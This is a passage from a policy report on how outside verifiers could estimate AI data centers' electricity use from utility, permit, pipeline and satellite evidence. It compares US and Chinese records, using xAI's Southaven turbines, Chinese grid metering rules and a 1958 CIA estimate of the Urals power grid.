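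The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, and its *Complaint* (2026) described 27 turbines installed between August and December 2025. The number was rising quickly by the time of the suit. Cleanview reports that the plaintiffs believed there were 33, and that the regulator later confirmed 46. In June, xAI gave the court its own list of turbines, with at least 1,445 MW of capacity. A month later, the company said in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* that it would remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027.

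| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | Not given | Court exhibit, cited by Pallone |
| January 6, 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | Court exhibit and the NAACP's complaint |
| May 9, 2026 | 57 | Not given | xAI's court filing, cited by Pallone |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
| June 2026 | At least 60 | At least 1,445 MW | xAI's court filing, cited by Pallone |
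| July 30, 2026 | 69 | Not given | xAI's statement |

Cleanview's count of the turbines from satellite images was within two of the company's own figure for a few days earlier, which suggests that remote observation works well for large turbines in the open. But the count gives only an upper bound on the site's power draw, because an operator normally keeps some turbines in reserve.

The bound was fairly tight. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 946 MW as of June. At its usual peak ratio of 1.4 between total facility power and IT power, the whole facility would need 1,324 MW, or 92% of the capacity that xAI declared to the court. Epoch AI also compared two independent signs of the site's size and found that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW.

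The permits would have misled a verifier who relied on them alone. On March 10, 2026, Mississippi's permit board voted to let xAI install 41 permanent turbines (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*). These total about 1.2 GW, but xAI had not installed any of them by mid-May. The approved capacity was close to the capacity then running only by coincidence, because the permit covered none of the machines in operation.

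### What the lawsuit revealed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in a January 2026 rule that it has always treated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources. Two weeks later, thermal drone footage showed turbines still running without permits at Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice and SELC represent the NAACP in the lawsuit.

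*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case on October 30 and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. If other courts agree, developers will find it harder to bring in hundreds of megawatts of turbines without leaving a permit file.

The lawsuit has produced better data than any of the regular reporting systems. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, which is direct evidence that the turbines carry the load. The company also had to give dates and capacities to the court. But this kind of evidence depends on a law that lets private groups sue polluters, neighbors who object and a judge who lets the case go ahead. Here, it also came out months after the turbines started.

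The US Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing in June that cutting the site's power would threaten national security because the military uses Grok, xAI's chatbot. The court rejected the attempt in October. Under an AI agreement, a host state might have similar reasons to protect its most important data centers from questions about their power supply, and a foreign verifier could not count on a court to overrule it.

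### Air permits

An air permit is usually the most detailed public record of an on-site power plant. It often gives the model, number and capacity of the machines, so Cleanview used permits to identify equipment that press releases did not mention. Developers normally need a permit before construction, so the file may be public a year or more before the plant produces power. Mississippi must open applications for major new sources of air pollution to public comment.

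Whether a plant needs a major permit depends on how much it could pollute. According to the NAACP's complaint, the threshold for such plants in areas that meet federal air standards is 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. The 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 495 MW, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. At that rate, a plant of about 73 MW would reach the threshold. A smaller plant would normally need at most a simpler state permit, with less detail and less publicity.

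Cleaner equipment lets a plant have more capacity before its emissions reach the threshold, which could leave less information in public files. Thomas reports that Bloom Energy fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. If that reduction applied to the Southaven rate, a plant could reach about 900 MW before it emitted 250 tons of nitrogen oxides. Developers have started to choose fuel cells partly for this reason. The backers of Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, replaced their planned turbines and diesel generators with up to 2,450 MW of fuel cells after local opposition.

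Permits for backup generators cause the opposite error, an overestimate. The generators' total capacity can exceed the site's peak demand because designers add spare units to each hall. An analyst who added the example site's 130 MW of diesel generators to its 100 MW grid connection would count 230 MW, even though the generators are there to replace the grid supply. The operating hours allowed in a permit usually show whether the generators are for backup or main power. Federal rules limit emergency engines to 100 hours a year of testing and other non-emergency running, while a permit for a main power plant normally allows it to run all year.

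EIA has tried to collect these permits centrally. In February 2026, the agency asked state air offices for lists of companies with permits for backup generators, and then sought emergency approval to survey 56 permitting offices in the states, the territories and Washington, DC, according to comments by the Maine Attorney General (2026) and other states. The need for a survey suggests that no complete federal list existed. An inspectorate that wanted one would have to compile it from the same scattered files.

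States can also reduce the public records that on-site plants leave. A 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants that, according to Thomas, requires no public notice or hearing. Ohio leads the country in on-site capacity under construction for data centers.

### Power plant reports to EIA

Power plant owners describe their generators to EIA each year on Form EIA-860, and EIA publishes the responses plant by plant. Form EIA-923 covers how much electricity each plant generated and how much fuel it burned, monthly for some plants and yearly for the rest. Owners that are not utilities also report how much of that electricity the facility used itself. For a data center with its own turbines, this figure is close to the amount of electricity that the utility's meter does not record.

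A data center's on-site plant is rarely too small to have to report on Form EIA-860, because the threshold is 1 MW for all the generators at a site together. The grid connection matters more, because EIA's instructions require an existing plant to report only if its generators, or the facility they stand in, are connected to the grid. Under EIA's supporting statement, the connected plant or facility must also be able to draw power from the grid or deliver power to it.

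The example data center would have to file because it takes 40 MW from the grid as well as 30 MW from its turbines, but a data center with no grid connection would not, however large its plant. Thomas describes two planned campuses that would generate all their power without a utility connection: Monarch in West Virginia, with 2 GW in its first phase, and Joule in Utah, with 4 GW on order. If they open in that form, the main US register of power plants could omit two of the country's largest gas plants. The data center survey that EIA proposed in November might fill the gap, but EIA has promised to publish only totals from it.

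The Colossus 2 data center takes no utility power, but Cleanview notes that the Southaven site kept high-voltage lines to a nearby TVA gas plant. Whether xAI has to report would depend on whether the turbines or the facility can exchange power over those lines.

### Emissions monitors

Large US power plants have instruments that record their emissions every hour. Under EPA's Acid Rain Program, operators also report the heat in the fuel and the electrical output of each unit. EPA publishes the data every quarter. For a gas-fired unit, the heat figure normally comes from a meter on the fuel pipe, so it can serve as a second measurement of output.

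Hourly data would show a verifier when a site started to fill up, whether it ran around the clock and when it shut down. But the program generally covers units of more than 25 MW that produce electricity for sale, and many on-site generators fail one of those conditions. Of the 41 permanent turbines in xAI's permit, 17 are below the size threshold, at 16.5 MW each. The other 24 are 35 or 50 MW, but a company that uses all its own power could argue that it sells none. The case for coverage is stronger when another company owns the plant and sells the power to the data center, as with the plants that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio.

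Plants outside the program must still meet the conditions of their own permits, which may require fuel records, occasional exhaust tests or continuous monitors. Researchers and journalists can often get these records from the state regulator through a public records request, though months late and in a format that differs by state. Temporary turbines without permits would not be subject to these conditions.

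### Following the gas

A plant can avoid the grid, but it still needs fuel. Suppose a gas plant supplies a steady 100 MW and turns 38% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. Heat in American gas records is usually in British thermal units (Btu), with 3.412 million Btu to a megawatt-hour and about 1,037 Btu in a cubic foot of gas. The plant's daily fuel is then:

100 MW × 24 hours ÷ 0.38 ≈ 6,316 MWh of heat

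6,316 MWh × 3.412 million Btu per MWh ≈ 21,550 million Btu

21,550 million Btu ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot ≈ 20.8 million cubic feet

The plant therefore burns about 21 million cubic feet of gas a day. At the same efficiency, the 1,445 MW of turbines at Southaven would burn about 300 million cubic feet a day if they all ran at full output.

A verifier would work backward from gas use to power, and the main uncertainty would be the turbine's efficiency. At efficiencies from 33% to 42%, the same 20.8 million cubic feet of gas a day would generate 87 to 111 MW. Knowing the turbine model would narrow the range. The verifier would also have to check how efficiency is defined, because manufacturers usually leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapor. A turbine with an advertised efficiency of 38% would need about 23 million cubic feet a day for the same output.

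In the United States, FERC requires interstate pipelines to post the volume of gas scheduled for each delivery point every day. If a data center's power plant has its own delivery point, anyone can track its approximate daily fuel use on the pipeline's website. The posted figures are the amounts customers have arranged to take, which can differ from the amounts that flow. The pipeline company also meters the gas there, and its billing records would be better evidence.

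Many plants would not show up so clearly. A gas utility may supply the data center from a delivery point that also serves a whole town, and the utility does not publish individual customers' use. Pipelines that stay within one state do not have to make the daily postings required of interstate pipelines. FERC tried to extend the requirement to the larger ones, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2011. The gap is serious in Texas, which has a large network of such pipelines and more planned on-site generating capacity for data centers than any other state.

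An operator could avoid pipelines by trucking in diesel, but only on a small scale. At 38% efficiency, a 100 MW plant would burn about 157,000 gallons a day, or 17 full tanker trucks. A 5 MW plant would need less than one truckload a day, which would attract little attention at an industrial site.

### Captive coal and direct renewable supply in China

In China, large factories have long run their own power plants, mostly on coal. Officials put the capacity of these captive plants at about 142 GW at the end of 2016, about 115 GW of it coal-fired. Aluminum smelters, steelworks and chemical plants own many of them. The aluminum and textile group Weiqiao, in Shandong province, built its own local grid, separate from State Grid's. A computing hall inside such a complex could draw tens of megawatts without adding to State Grid's sales.

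The publicly known Chinese data centers with dedicated supply mostly use wind and solar power. In May 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, which directs economic planning, and the National Energy Administration made this easier by issuing a notice with rules for "green power direct connection", in which a renewable plant supplies a single user over its own line. Previously, a plant generally had to sell its power through the public grid. Data centers have a strong reason to use the policy, because the government wants new ones in its national computing hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources.

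A directly connected project may operate with or without a link to the public grid. If it has a link, the user must consume at least 60% of the electricity the renewable plant can produce, and that power must cover at least 30% of the user's total demand, rising to 35% by 2030. If the example data center were such a project, at least 184 of its 613 GWh would come over the private line, so its recorded grid purchases would be at most 429 GWh.

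CICC Data has combined a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with dedicated wind, solar and battery capacity. Another developer has put a data center under the sea off Shanghai, with a planned capacity of 24 MW and most of its power from offshore wind. Both are far smaller than the gas-powered sites in the United States, and both can draw on the grid when the wind drops. A large AI data center supplied only by wind and sun would need a lot of spare capacity and storage.

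The notice also requires the grid company to install separate meters for the project's generation, its own consumption and its storage, which limits how much evidence the policy removes. For projects with a grid link, State Grid or its southern counterpart should therefore have the readings that an American utility lacks. A foreign verifier would have to get them from a company owned by the host state.

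Captive coal plants leave other records, several similar to American ones. They need pollution permits, which the environment ministry publishes on a national website, and large plants have automatic chimney monitors that send readings to the authorities. Any plant that emits at least 26,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year must also report its fuel use to the national carbon market. At 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for coal, a plant would reach that level with an average output of only 3.3 MW. China has no equivalent of the data that American interstate pipelines publish daily, and private groups cannot easily use its courts to force a strategic company to disclose its equipment.

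Coal deliveries are hard to hide. A 100 MW plant with the same 38% efficiency would burn roughly 1,000 tonnes of ordinary coal a day, enough to fill about 14 railway wagons. But it is difficult to tell what the coal was for, because many captive plants also supply steam to the factory, and the factory's own demand for power changes with its output. An extra 30 MW for computing would add about 300 tonnes a day, which the operator of a large smelter could explain as higher production.

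Wind and solar plants are large and stand in the open, though they have no fuel supply or chimney to observe. A solar farm that averaged 15% of its capacity over the year would need about 140 MW of panels to deliver the 184 GWh in the example. Satellites can easily measure the farm's area, and weather data can put a reasonable upper bound on its output. Neither would show how much of that output went to the data center and how much to the grid.

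### How much evidence is lost

Generating 100 MW or more on site mostly moves the evidence of power use from the utility meter to the generating equipment and its fuel supply. A plant of that size needs machines that can be counted in satellite images, exhaust that a thermal camera can detect and fuel that an outside supplier must deliver. Colossus 2 had no utility meter, yet outsiders estimated its generating capacity to within about 10% of the company's own figure. They were much less certain of its actual energy use, which nobody outside the company has published.

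For a site off the grid, a verifier might have less frequent evidence than a revenue meter's readings, such as only a daily gas volume, a monthly fuel report or a satellite image every few weeks. Those would be enough to check an annual limit on energy, but a week of unusually high use could easily go unnoticed between two satellite images.

With on-site supply, there is also no utility to measure the power independently. When the data center owns the generators, it also keeps the record of their output. A gas supplier's bills can partly replace the utility's, since the supplier also has to bill accurately. If the data center's owner also owns the solar farm or coal mine that supplies the energy, there may be no outside bill to compare.

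On-site generation removes the most evidence at small sites. A 5 MW gas plant would burn about a million cubic feet of gas a day, probably supplied by an ordinary gas utility that publishes nothing about individual customers. The plant would need little space and could stay far below the threshold for a major air permit. Without a grid connection, it would also have no duty to file with EIA. The gas utility would still bill the site, so a host state could search gas accounts much as it would electricity accounts. A foreign verifier without that access would have almost no evidence.

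Existing industrial sites offer more room to hide a computing load. Parshall estimates that about half of the roughly fifty US sites large enough to hide a 32 MW load run on their own generation. Their permits, turbines and gas deliveries would look legitimate because they were there before the chips. An inspector would have to compare the plant's fuel use with its output of steel or chemicals, or trace the cables from the generators. An agreement could require a meter on each generator.

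## Chinese grid and government records

China already requires energy users to meter their consumption, and large users must send their readings to the government. Officials can therefore see much of what an inspector would want to know about a data center. The public gets national totals and project documents that sometimes give a site's planned load.

### Three grid companies

Three state-owned companies deliver nearly all the electricity on China's public grid. State Grid covers most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid supplies Guangdong and four other southern provinces and regions. Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government, serves the center and west of Inner Mongolia, while State Grid serves the east.

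Inner Mongolia Power is by far the smallest of the three, but its area contains large AI sites. A regional policy, 内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), steers new data centers of 3,000 standard racks or more into a cluster with sites at Horinger and Ulanqab, and withholds support from projects elsewhere. Huawei already runs a campus at Horinger, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates has 170 MW of IT power. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale data center somewhere in the region. An agreement that opened only State Grid's records would leave out the whole Horinger cluster.

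Like American utilities, the grid companies have a revenue meter for each customer, and smart meters are now standard. The main difference is that three state-owned companies hold the readings for almost every account in China. The Chinese government could search those accounts by going to the three companies, while an American search on the same scale would involve nearly 3,000 utilities, many of them private.

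### What energy users have to report

Chinese officials also collect data from the customer's side of the meter. National rules in 国家质量监督检验检疫总局's *能源计量监督管理办法* (2010) require energy users to install suitable meters, keep an inventory of them and record each type of energy separately. The rules also forbid falsifying readings.

The heaviest users, called key energy-using units, must upload their data to online monitoring systems. The usual threshold is 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, a unit that lets officials add up different fuels. To convert it into megawatts, one can use 宣城市人民政府's *节能承诺书（节能审查意见）* (2022), a document about a public archive in the city of Xuancheng, which equates 2.0024 million kWh with 246.09 tonnes. That is about 0.123 kg per kWh, so:

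10,000,000 kg ÷ 0.123 kg per kWh ≈ 81 GWh a year

81 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9.3 MW

A data center that averages 9.3 MW or more would therefore be a key energy-using unit. Officials sometimes count the coal that power plants burn to make the electricity, roughly 0.3 kg per kWh, which would lower the threshold to 3.8 MW.

Shanghai sets a lower threshold than the national one. The city subsidizes companies that build energy management centers, and data centers qualify if they use at least 2,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, an average of 1.9 MW. Under *上海市用能单位能源管理中心验收办法*, the rules for approving these centers, a data center's system must collect consumption data in real time, run stably for at least six months and connect to the city's monitoring platform for data centers.

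Metering can also show how energy is used within a site. A separate Shanghai subsidy, described in 上海市市场监督管理局's *上海市重点用能单位能耗在线监测系统建设项目专项扶持资金管理办法*, requires companies to connect all their first-level meters, at least 95% of second-level meters and at least 80% of third-level meters. First-level meters measure the energy entering the site, second-level meters usually cover a building or department, and third-level meters cover large pieces of equipment. With good third-level data, an official could distinguish the energy used by the chillers from that used by the server halls.

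Officials have some ways to enforce these rules. In *关于做好2022年能源计量重点工作的通知* (2022), Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) announced reviews of metering at data centers. It also told its district offices to report large users that failed to upload data, so that energy officials could order them to comply or penalize them. The industry ministry's (工业和信息化部) national manual for inspecting data centers, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), covers company self-checks and how to calculate PUE from measurements.

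Practice in Shanghai is only weak evidence of practice elsewhere in China, because the city is rich and has tight limits on energy use. Shaanxi province has its own technical standard for online monitoring, *陕西省重点用能单位能耗在线监测系统技术规范* (2020), so the system extends inland. But the standard does not show how many meters work or how often anyone checks the readings.

The companies also supply this data themselves, and China's energy-saving targets give companies and local officials a reason to understate consumption. The central government can compare the data with the grid companies' bills. This comparison would be less useful to a foreign verifier, because the state controls the grid companies and could alter both sets of figures.

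### Searching for cryptocurrency miners

China has already used electricity data to look for computing that the government wanted to stop. Provinces began closing cryptocurrency mines in the spring of 2021. That September, the National Development and Reform Commission and other national bodies banned new mining projects and ordered local governments to phase out the existing ones. The national bodies also called for closer analysis of abnormal electricity use and stricter checks on requests to connect to the grid, partly to prevent miners from passing as data centers.

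The results were mixed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group that tracks Bitcoin mining, estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from more than 40% in the spring to zero in July and August, then returned to more than 20% by September. Miners can disguise their location, so they probably hid their activity over the summer instead of stopping and restarting. Bitcoin mining used around 100 TWh a year worldwide at the time, and a fifth of that would average more than 2 GW.

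Hidden mines that together drew gigawatts had thus kept running through several months of searching by a government with access to almost every meter. Some may have bought power directly from small hydroelectric plants, and some local officials may have had little interest in closing the mines. It is also unclear how many mines the authorities found from electricity data alone, because they could trace miners' internet traffic too. The crackdown is good evidence that China can search its grid records for computing loads, but not that such a search finds nearly all of them.

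### Published totals

China's public statistics on data centers are better than America's in one respect. The National Energy Administration (NEA) publishes monthly electricity consumption with a separate figure for "internet data services", while the United States has no official series of this kind. In October 2026 this sector used 9.9 TWh, or 1.1% of China's total of 870.9 TWh, according to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). From January to October it used 89.2 TWh, 40.8% more than in the same months of 2025.

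The October figure implies an average draw of 13.3 GW:

9.9 TWh ÷ 744 hours ≈ 13.3 GW

Consumption was 34.7% higher than a year earlier, an increase of about 3.4 GW in average draw. A verifier could use this trend to check whether China's declared data centers were growing at a plausible rate.

However, the sector does not cover all data centers, because Chinese statistics classify electricity by the customer's industry. A bank's server hall may count under finance, and a phone company's under telecommunications. The published growth rate implies that internet data services used about 63 TWh in the first ten months of 2025, or 76 TWh a year at that pace. The International Energy Agency estimated that China's data centers used about 100 TWh in 2024, so the NEA's series probably leaves out a substantial share of data centers' electricity use. The series also includes sites with no AI chips.

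The NEA rounds the monthly figure to the nearest 0.1 TWh, which is too coarse to show small sites. Over a 31-day month, 0.1 TWh is an average of 134 MW. The example data center averages 70 MW and would use 52 GWh in October, about half of that step. A gigawatt campus averaging 700 MW would add about 0.5 TWh, a fifth of the sector's growth over the past year, but the total would not show where the campus was.

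Regional figures come out less often than EIA's hourly data. The NEA released 2025 consumption by region on March 6, 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Regional electricity consumption data for the year 2025 released* (2026). Some cities publish more detail. 上海市经济信息化委's *关于发布《上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）》的通知* (2026), published by Shanghai's industry officials in May 2026, puts the city's 2025 consumption at 208.9 TWh and its summer peak at 42.16 GW. That works out to an average demand of 23.8 GW and a load factor of 0.57, so the example site would make up 0.3% of average demand.

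China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) collects more energy data than it publishes. Large companies file their figures online, and the bureau publishes the main results monthly and yearly, according to the outline of its energy survey, *能源统计调查制度主要内容*. China's Statistics Law bars officials from disclosing data that would identify a single respondent or using such data for anything but statistics. EIA works under very similar restrictions.

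### Approval papers for individual sites

Developers in China need several approvals before they can build a data center, and the documents for these approvals are the best public source on individual sites. Energy-conservation reviews should be the most useful, since they examine how much energy a project will consume. In Inner Mongolia, *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) prohibits companies from starting construction on a project that has not passed this review, or from operating one that is already built.

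Officials often publish only the outcome of their checks. At the end of 2025, Beijing's planning commission (北京市发展和改革委员会) checked whether projects were complying with the energy-conservation review rules. *2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists two large data center projects that officials inspected online on December 2. The table gives each project's owner and a finding of no violations, but no consumption, although officials must have had figures for both sites to check them.

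Some authorities publish figures. The Xuancheng document gives the archive's expected consumption as about 2 GWh a year. Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology (上海市经济信息化委, 2023) published a list of approved data center projects with the address, number of racks and design power of each. Several of the projects have 3,000 racks and a design power of 18 MW.

That works out at 6 kW per rack, which is too little for even one eight-chip H100 server, at 10.2 kW. The sites were probably meant for ordinary computing. A developer could still install fewer, denser racks, so the 18 MW is a better guide to the site's potential than the number of racks.

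### A 480 MW computing park in Ulanqab

Environmental reports can give much more detail, especially when a data center needs its own substation. Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, is developing an AI computing park in Ulanqab. In December 2025, its local subsidiary, 远景（乌兰察布）科技开发有限公司, completed a report on the park's substation, *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025). The park's total planned load is about 480 MW, with 160 MW planned for 2026 and another 320 MW for 2027.

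The Ulanqab report also includes the substation's exact coordinates, its layout and a construction schedule from March to September 2026. Two 220-kilovolt lines would run to a switching station and a third to a renewable power plant's substation. A verifier could use these details to find the site on satellite images, check whether construction is on schedule and list the lines that need meters.

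The transformers' capacity provides a rough check on the stated load. It is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which equal megawatts when the power factor is 1. The substation would start with two 160 MVA transformers, so either one could carry the whole first phase if the other failed. A third would raise the total to 480 MVA, which matches the park's full load, but with one transformer out of service the substation could deliver at most 320 MW. The second phase will therefore probably need more equipment than the report describes.

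If the park reached 480 MW and averaged 60–80% of that, Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, it would use about 2,500 to 3,400 GWh a year. This forecast is based on a planning document. When Envision's subsidiary filed the report, construction of the park's first phase had not begun, and its main environmental report was still awaiting approval. The substation paper also contains at least one error, since it gives the transformers' lower voltages as 10 kilovolts in one place and as 110 and 35 kilovolts in another.

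Even so, the public can learn more about this site's planned load than about that of Meta's Hyperion campus, because the key number is redacted from Hyperion's case file.

### Other substations, tenders and completion notices

The Volcano Cloud computing center in Datong, Shanxi province, has two phases in operation and is planning an expansion. Its substation report, 火山云（大同）科技有限公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026), lists three 150 MVA transformers and 72 outgoing 10-kilovolt lines. An analyst can infer from the transformer ratings that the new substation could carry up to 450 MW, or 300 MW if the operator always kept one transformer's worth of capacity in reserve.

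The same report specifies metering transformers of accuracy class 0.2S, which keep their error within 0.2% over most of their range, comparable to the better American revenue meters. A normal Chinese substation therefore already has the equipment for precise monitoring, and the difficulty for a foreign verifier is getting the readings.

Some reports disclose less. 山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026), which another Datong data center released in July 2026, covers the center's own 220-kilovolt substation. It is labeled a "public version" and leaves the coordinates and the contact person's details blank. It still names the town and the industrial site, so an analyst could probably find the substation with satellite images.

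Approval papers sometimes also cover a site's own power supply. For instance, *关于第十三师新星市算力产业园源网荷储一体化项目环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), an approval for a computing park in Xinjiang, describes 50 MW of solar panels with batteries and a private line to the park.

Tenders and completion notices can help establish a site's timeline. A tender for transformers or cooling equipment may give the number and rating of the machines, though the buyer can change the order later. A completion notice shows that a building is nearly ready. Epoch AI used a September 2026 notice to estimate when Huawei's next building at Horinger would start operating. Neither kind of document records how much power a site has drawn.

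The papers also cover only projects that went through the normal approval process. A military data center could follow a separate, secret procedure, and a small site might share an existing factory's substation. As with American connection files, a missing public document is not evidence that a site does not exist.

### Legal limits on release

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, grades data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. "Important data" normally need a government security assessment before anyone can send them abroad. "Core data", which concern national security and the most vital parts of the economy, have even stricter protection.

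The NEA has since issued rules that apply the law to energy. They were issued on December 8, 2025 and run for five years from July 1, 2026, according to SESEC's *China Releases Trial Measures on Data Security Management in the Energy Sector*. They cover data from the planning, production and consumption of energy, among other activities. An NEA official told the newspaper 中国能源报 (2025) that they were the energy sector's first regulatory document under the Data Security Law. The rules set requirements for processing important and core data, sending them abroad and passing them to other organizations. On June 30, 2026, the NEA released a guide to classifying energy data, according to Trivium China's *State releases new data classifications for energy industry* (2026).

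These rules do not make all energy data secret. The NEA was still publishing its figure for internet data services in November, more than four months after the rules took effect. The Volcano Cloud report from March included coordinates, but the second Datong report, which appeared the month the rules took effect, did not. The rules may have made companies or officials more cautious, but two documents are too few to show it.

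Officials would decide whether one data center's meter readings count as important data. A list for Beijing's free-trade zone, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (2025), suggests they would be cautious. It requires a security assessment before a company exports data that reveal how a region's car-charging network operates, including the location, use and running hours of charging stations. Readings from a group of large AI data centers seem at least as sensitive.

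The Data Security Law also bars people and organizations in China, including grid companies, from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. An analyst who collected unpublished load data inside China would run a further risk, because the country's 2023 Counter-Espionage Law covers data related to national security and interests.

China could still share readings under an agreement, because the state can grant exceptions to these restrictions. The Data Security Law allows the authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties that China has joined. An agreement would need to specify the data and who may receive them, since a general promise of transparency would leave each request to the judgment of Chinese officials.

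### American and Chinese records compared

The two countries differ most in the evidence that surrounds a site's power use. The readings themselves are closed in both.

| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National data center use | Estimates from models, with a survey proposed for 2027 | Monthly total for internet data services |
| Regional demand | Hourly | Yearly totals, and peaks for some cities |
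| Connection requests | Mostly totals | No public queue |
| Supply contract | Sometimes in a case file, usually redacted | Normally closed |
| Planned load of one site | Often confidential | In some approval papers |
| On-site power plants | Air permits, and plant reports to EIA if there is a grid link | Pollution permits and some project approvals |
| Flow on a site's power lines | Commercial estimates for some sites | No comparable commercial service |
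| One site's yearly consumption | Normally closed | Normally closed |
| One site's meter readings | Closed to the public, held by the utility | Closed to the public, held by a state-owned grid company |

American records come from more independent parties than Chinese records do. Utilities, competing companies, state commissions and environmental groups have their own reasons to examine a project, and they sometimes contradict each other in public, as they did over xAI's turbines. This would make a false declaration harder to maintain. In China, the company, the grid operator and the regulator may all answer to the same government, so agreement among their figures would be weaker evidence that the figures are accurate.

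The Chinese government could probably assemble meter readings faster than the US government. It already monitors large electricity users online and controls the companies that own the revenue meters. The US government would first have to identify its data centers, collect readings from many utilities and find a legal way around their confidentiality rules. If both countries agreed to exchange hourly readings for every site above 10 MW, the United States, rather than China, might need new laws and more time.

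The exchange would also be worth more to the American side. A Chinese analyst can read ERCOT's slides, follow a pipeline's daily gas postings and perhaps buy sensor data on the power lines of a Texas data center. An American analyst has much less data to work with in China. Chinese negotiators would learn relatively little from American meter readings that they could not already estimate, so they might ask for something else in return, such as access to records of where AI chips are.

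## Estimating a facility's power from outside when records are closed

An analyst who cannot get a site's records can still estimate how much power it uses from what is visible outside it. Intelligence agencies did this long before AI data centers existed.

### The Urals power grid, 1958

In the 1950s, the CIA wanted to know how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. A plant's output of these materials was proportional to the power it consumed, so analysts tried to estimate that power. Three sites in the Urals mattered most: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. Soviet censors treated information about the region's electricity as secret. The CIA had only two serious studies of the whole network, both German reports from 1944.

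*The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the agency got its estimate. In August 1958, Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, found a photograph of the Urals grid control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed a large wall diagram of power plants, substations and the lines between them. The censor had covered the names and meters with tape, and the photograph left out the edges of the diagram.

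Reeves started with a panel whose pattern of outgoing lines matched a trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station. Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow those lines across the photograph to the next panel and continue from there. He could also check his reading of the symbols against the observations of a British delegation that visited two of the region's plants in 1957. The delegation had seen five generators at one plant and eight at the other, and the panels he had matched to those plants showed the same numbers.

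Filling in the rest took about five months. Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs and some pictures taken from balloons. One book gave the length of a new power line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and got only as far as Verkh Neyvinsk, so the line evidently went to the enrichment plant there.

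Reeves took the dots on the substation panels to be switches, not transformers, so he could not use them to estimate how much power flowed through each substation. Instead, he used a form of energy balance, working out the flows from the number of lines and the output of the power plants connected to them. In April 1959 he put the supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and Kyshtym's consumption at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. The complex near Nizhnyaya Tura apparently used up to 100 MW.

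That July, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. The pictures confirmed that the dots were switches and indicated that the 1,000 MW estimate was only about 10% too high. This checked one estimate against another, because nobody in the CIA ever saw a meter reading. The enrichment plant was also a very large part of its grid. A later CIA report, drawing on satellite photographs, put the capacity available in the Urals at about 6,500 MW, and 1,000 MW would be 15% of that.

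### From cooling equipment to megawatts

When a site lacks good documents, Epoch AI's main method for estimating its power starts from the heat the site has to remove. Analysts buy a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. A statistical model then uses each unit's number of fans, fan diameter and floor space to estimate how much heat it can remove. Epoch AI fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with separate versions for different types of equipment.

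Two formulas turn heat into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The estimate includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying by the peak PUE then adds the rest of the site's load. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence for a different value.

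Suppose an image shows 60 chillers beside a data center, and the model gives each a capacity of 1.5 MW (these figures are invented). Together they could remove 90 MW of heat. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives 75 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW for the whole facility. These are all capacities, and actual power use could be lower, since the chillers would look the same if half the server racks were empty.

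### How large the errors are

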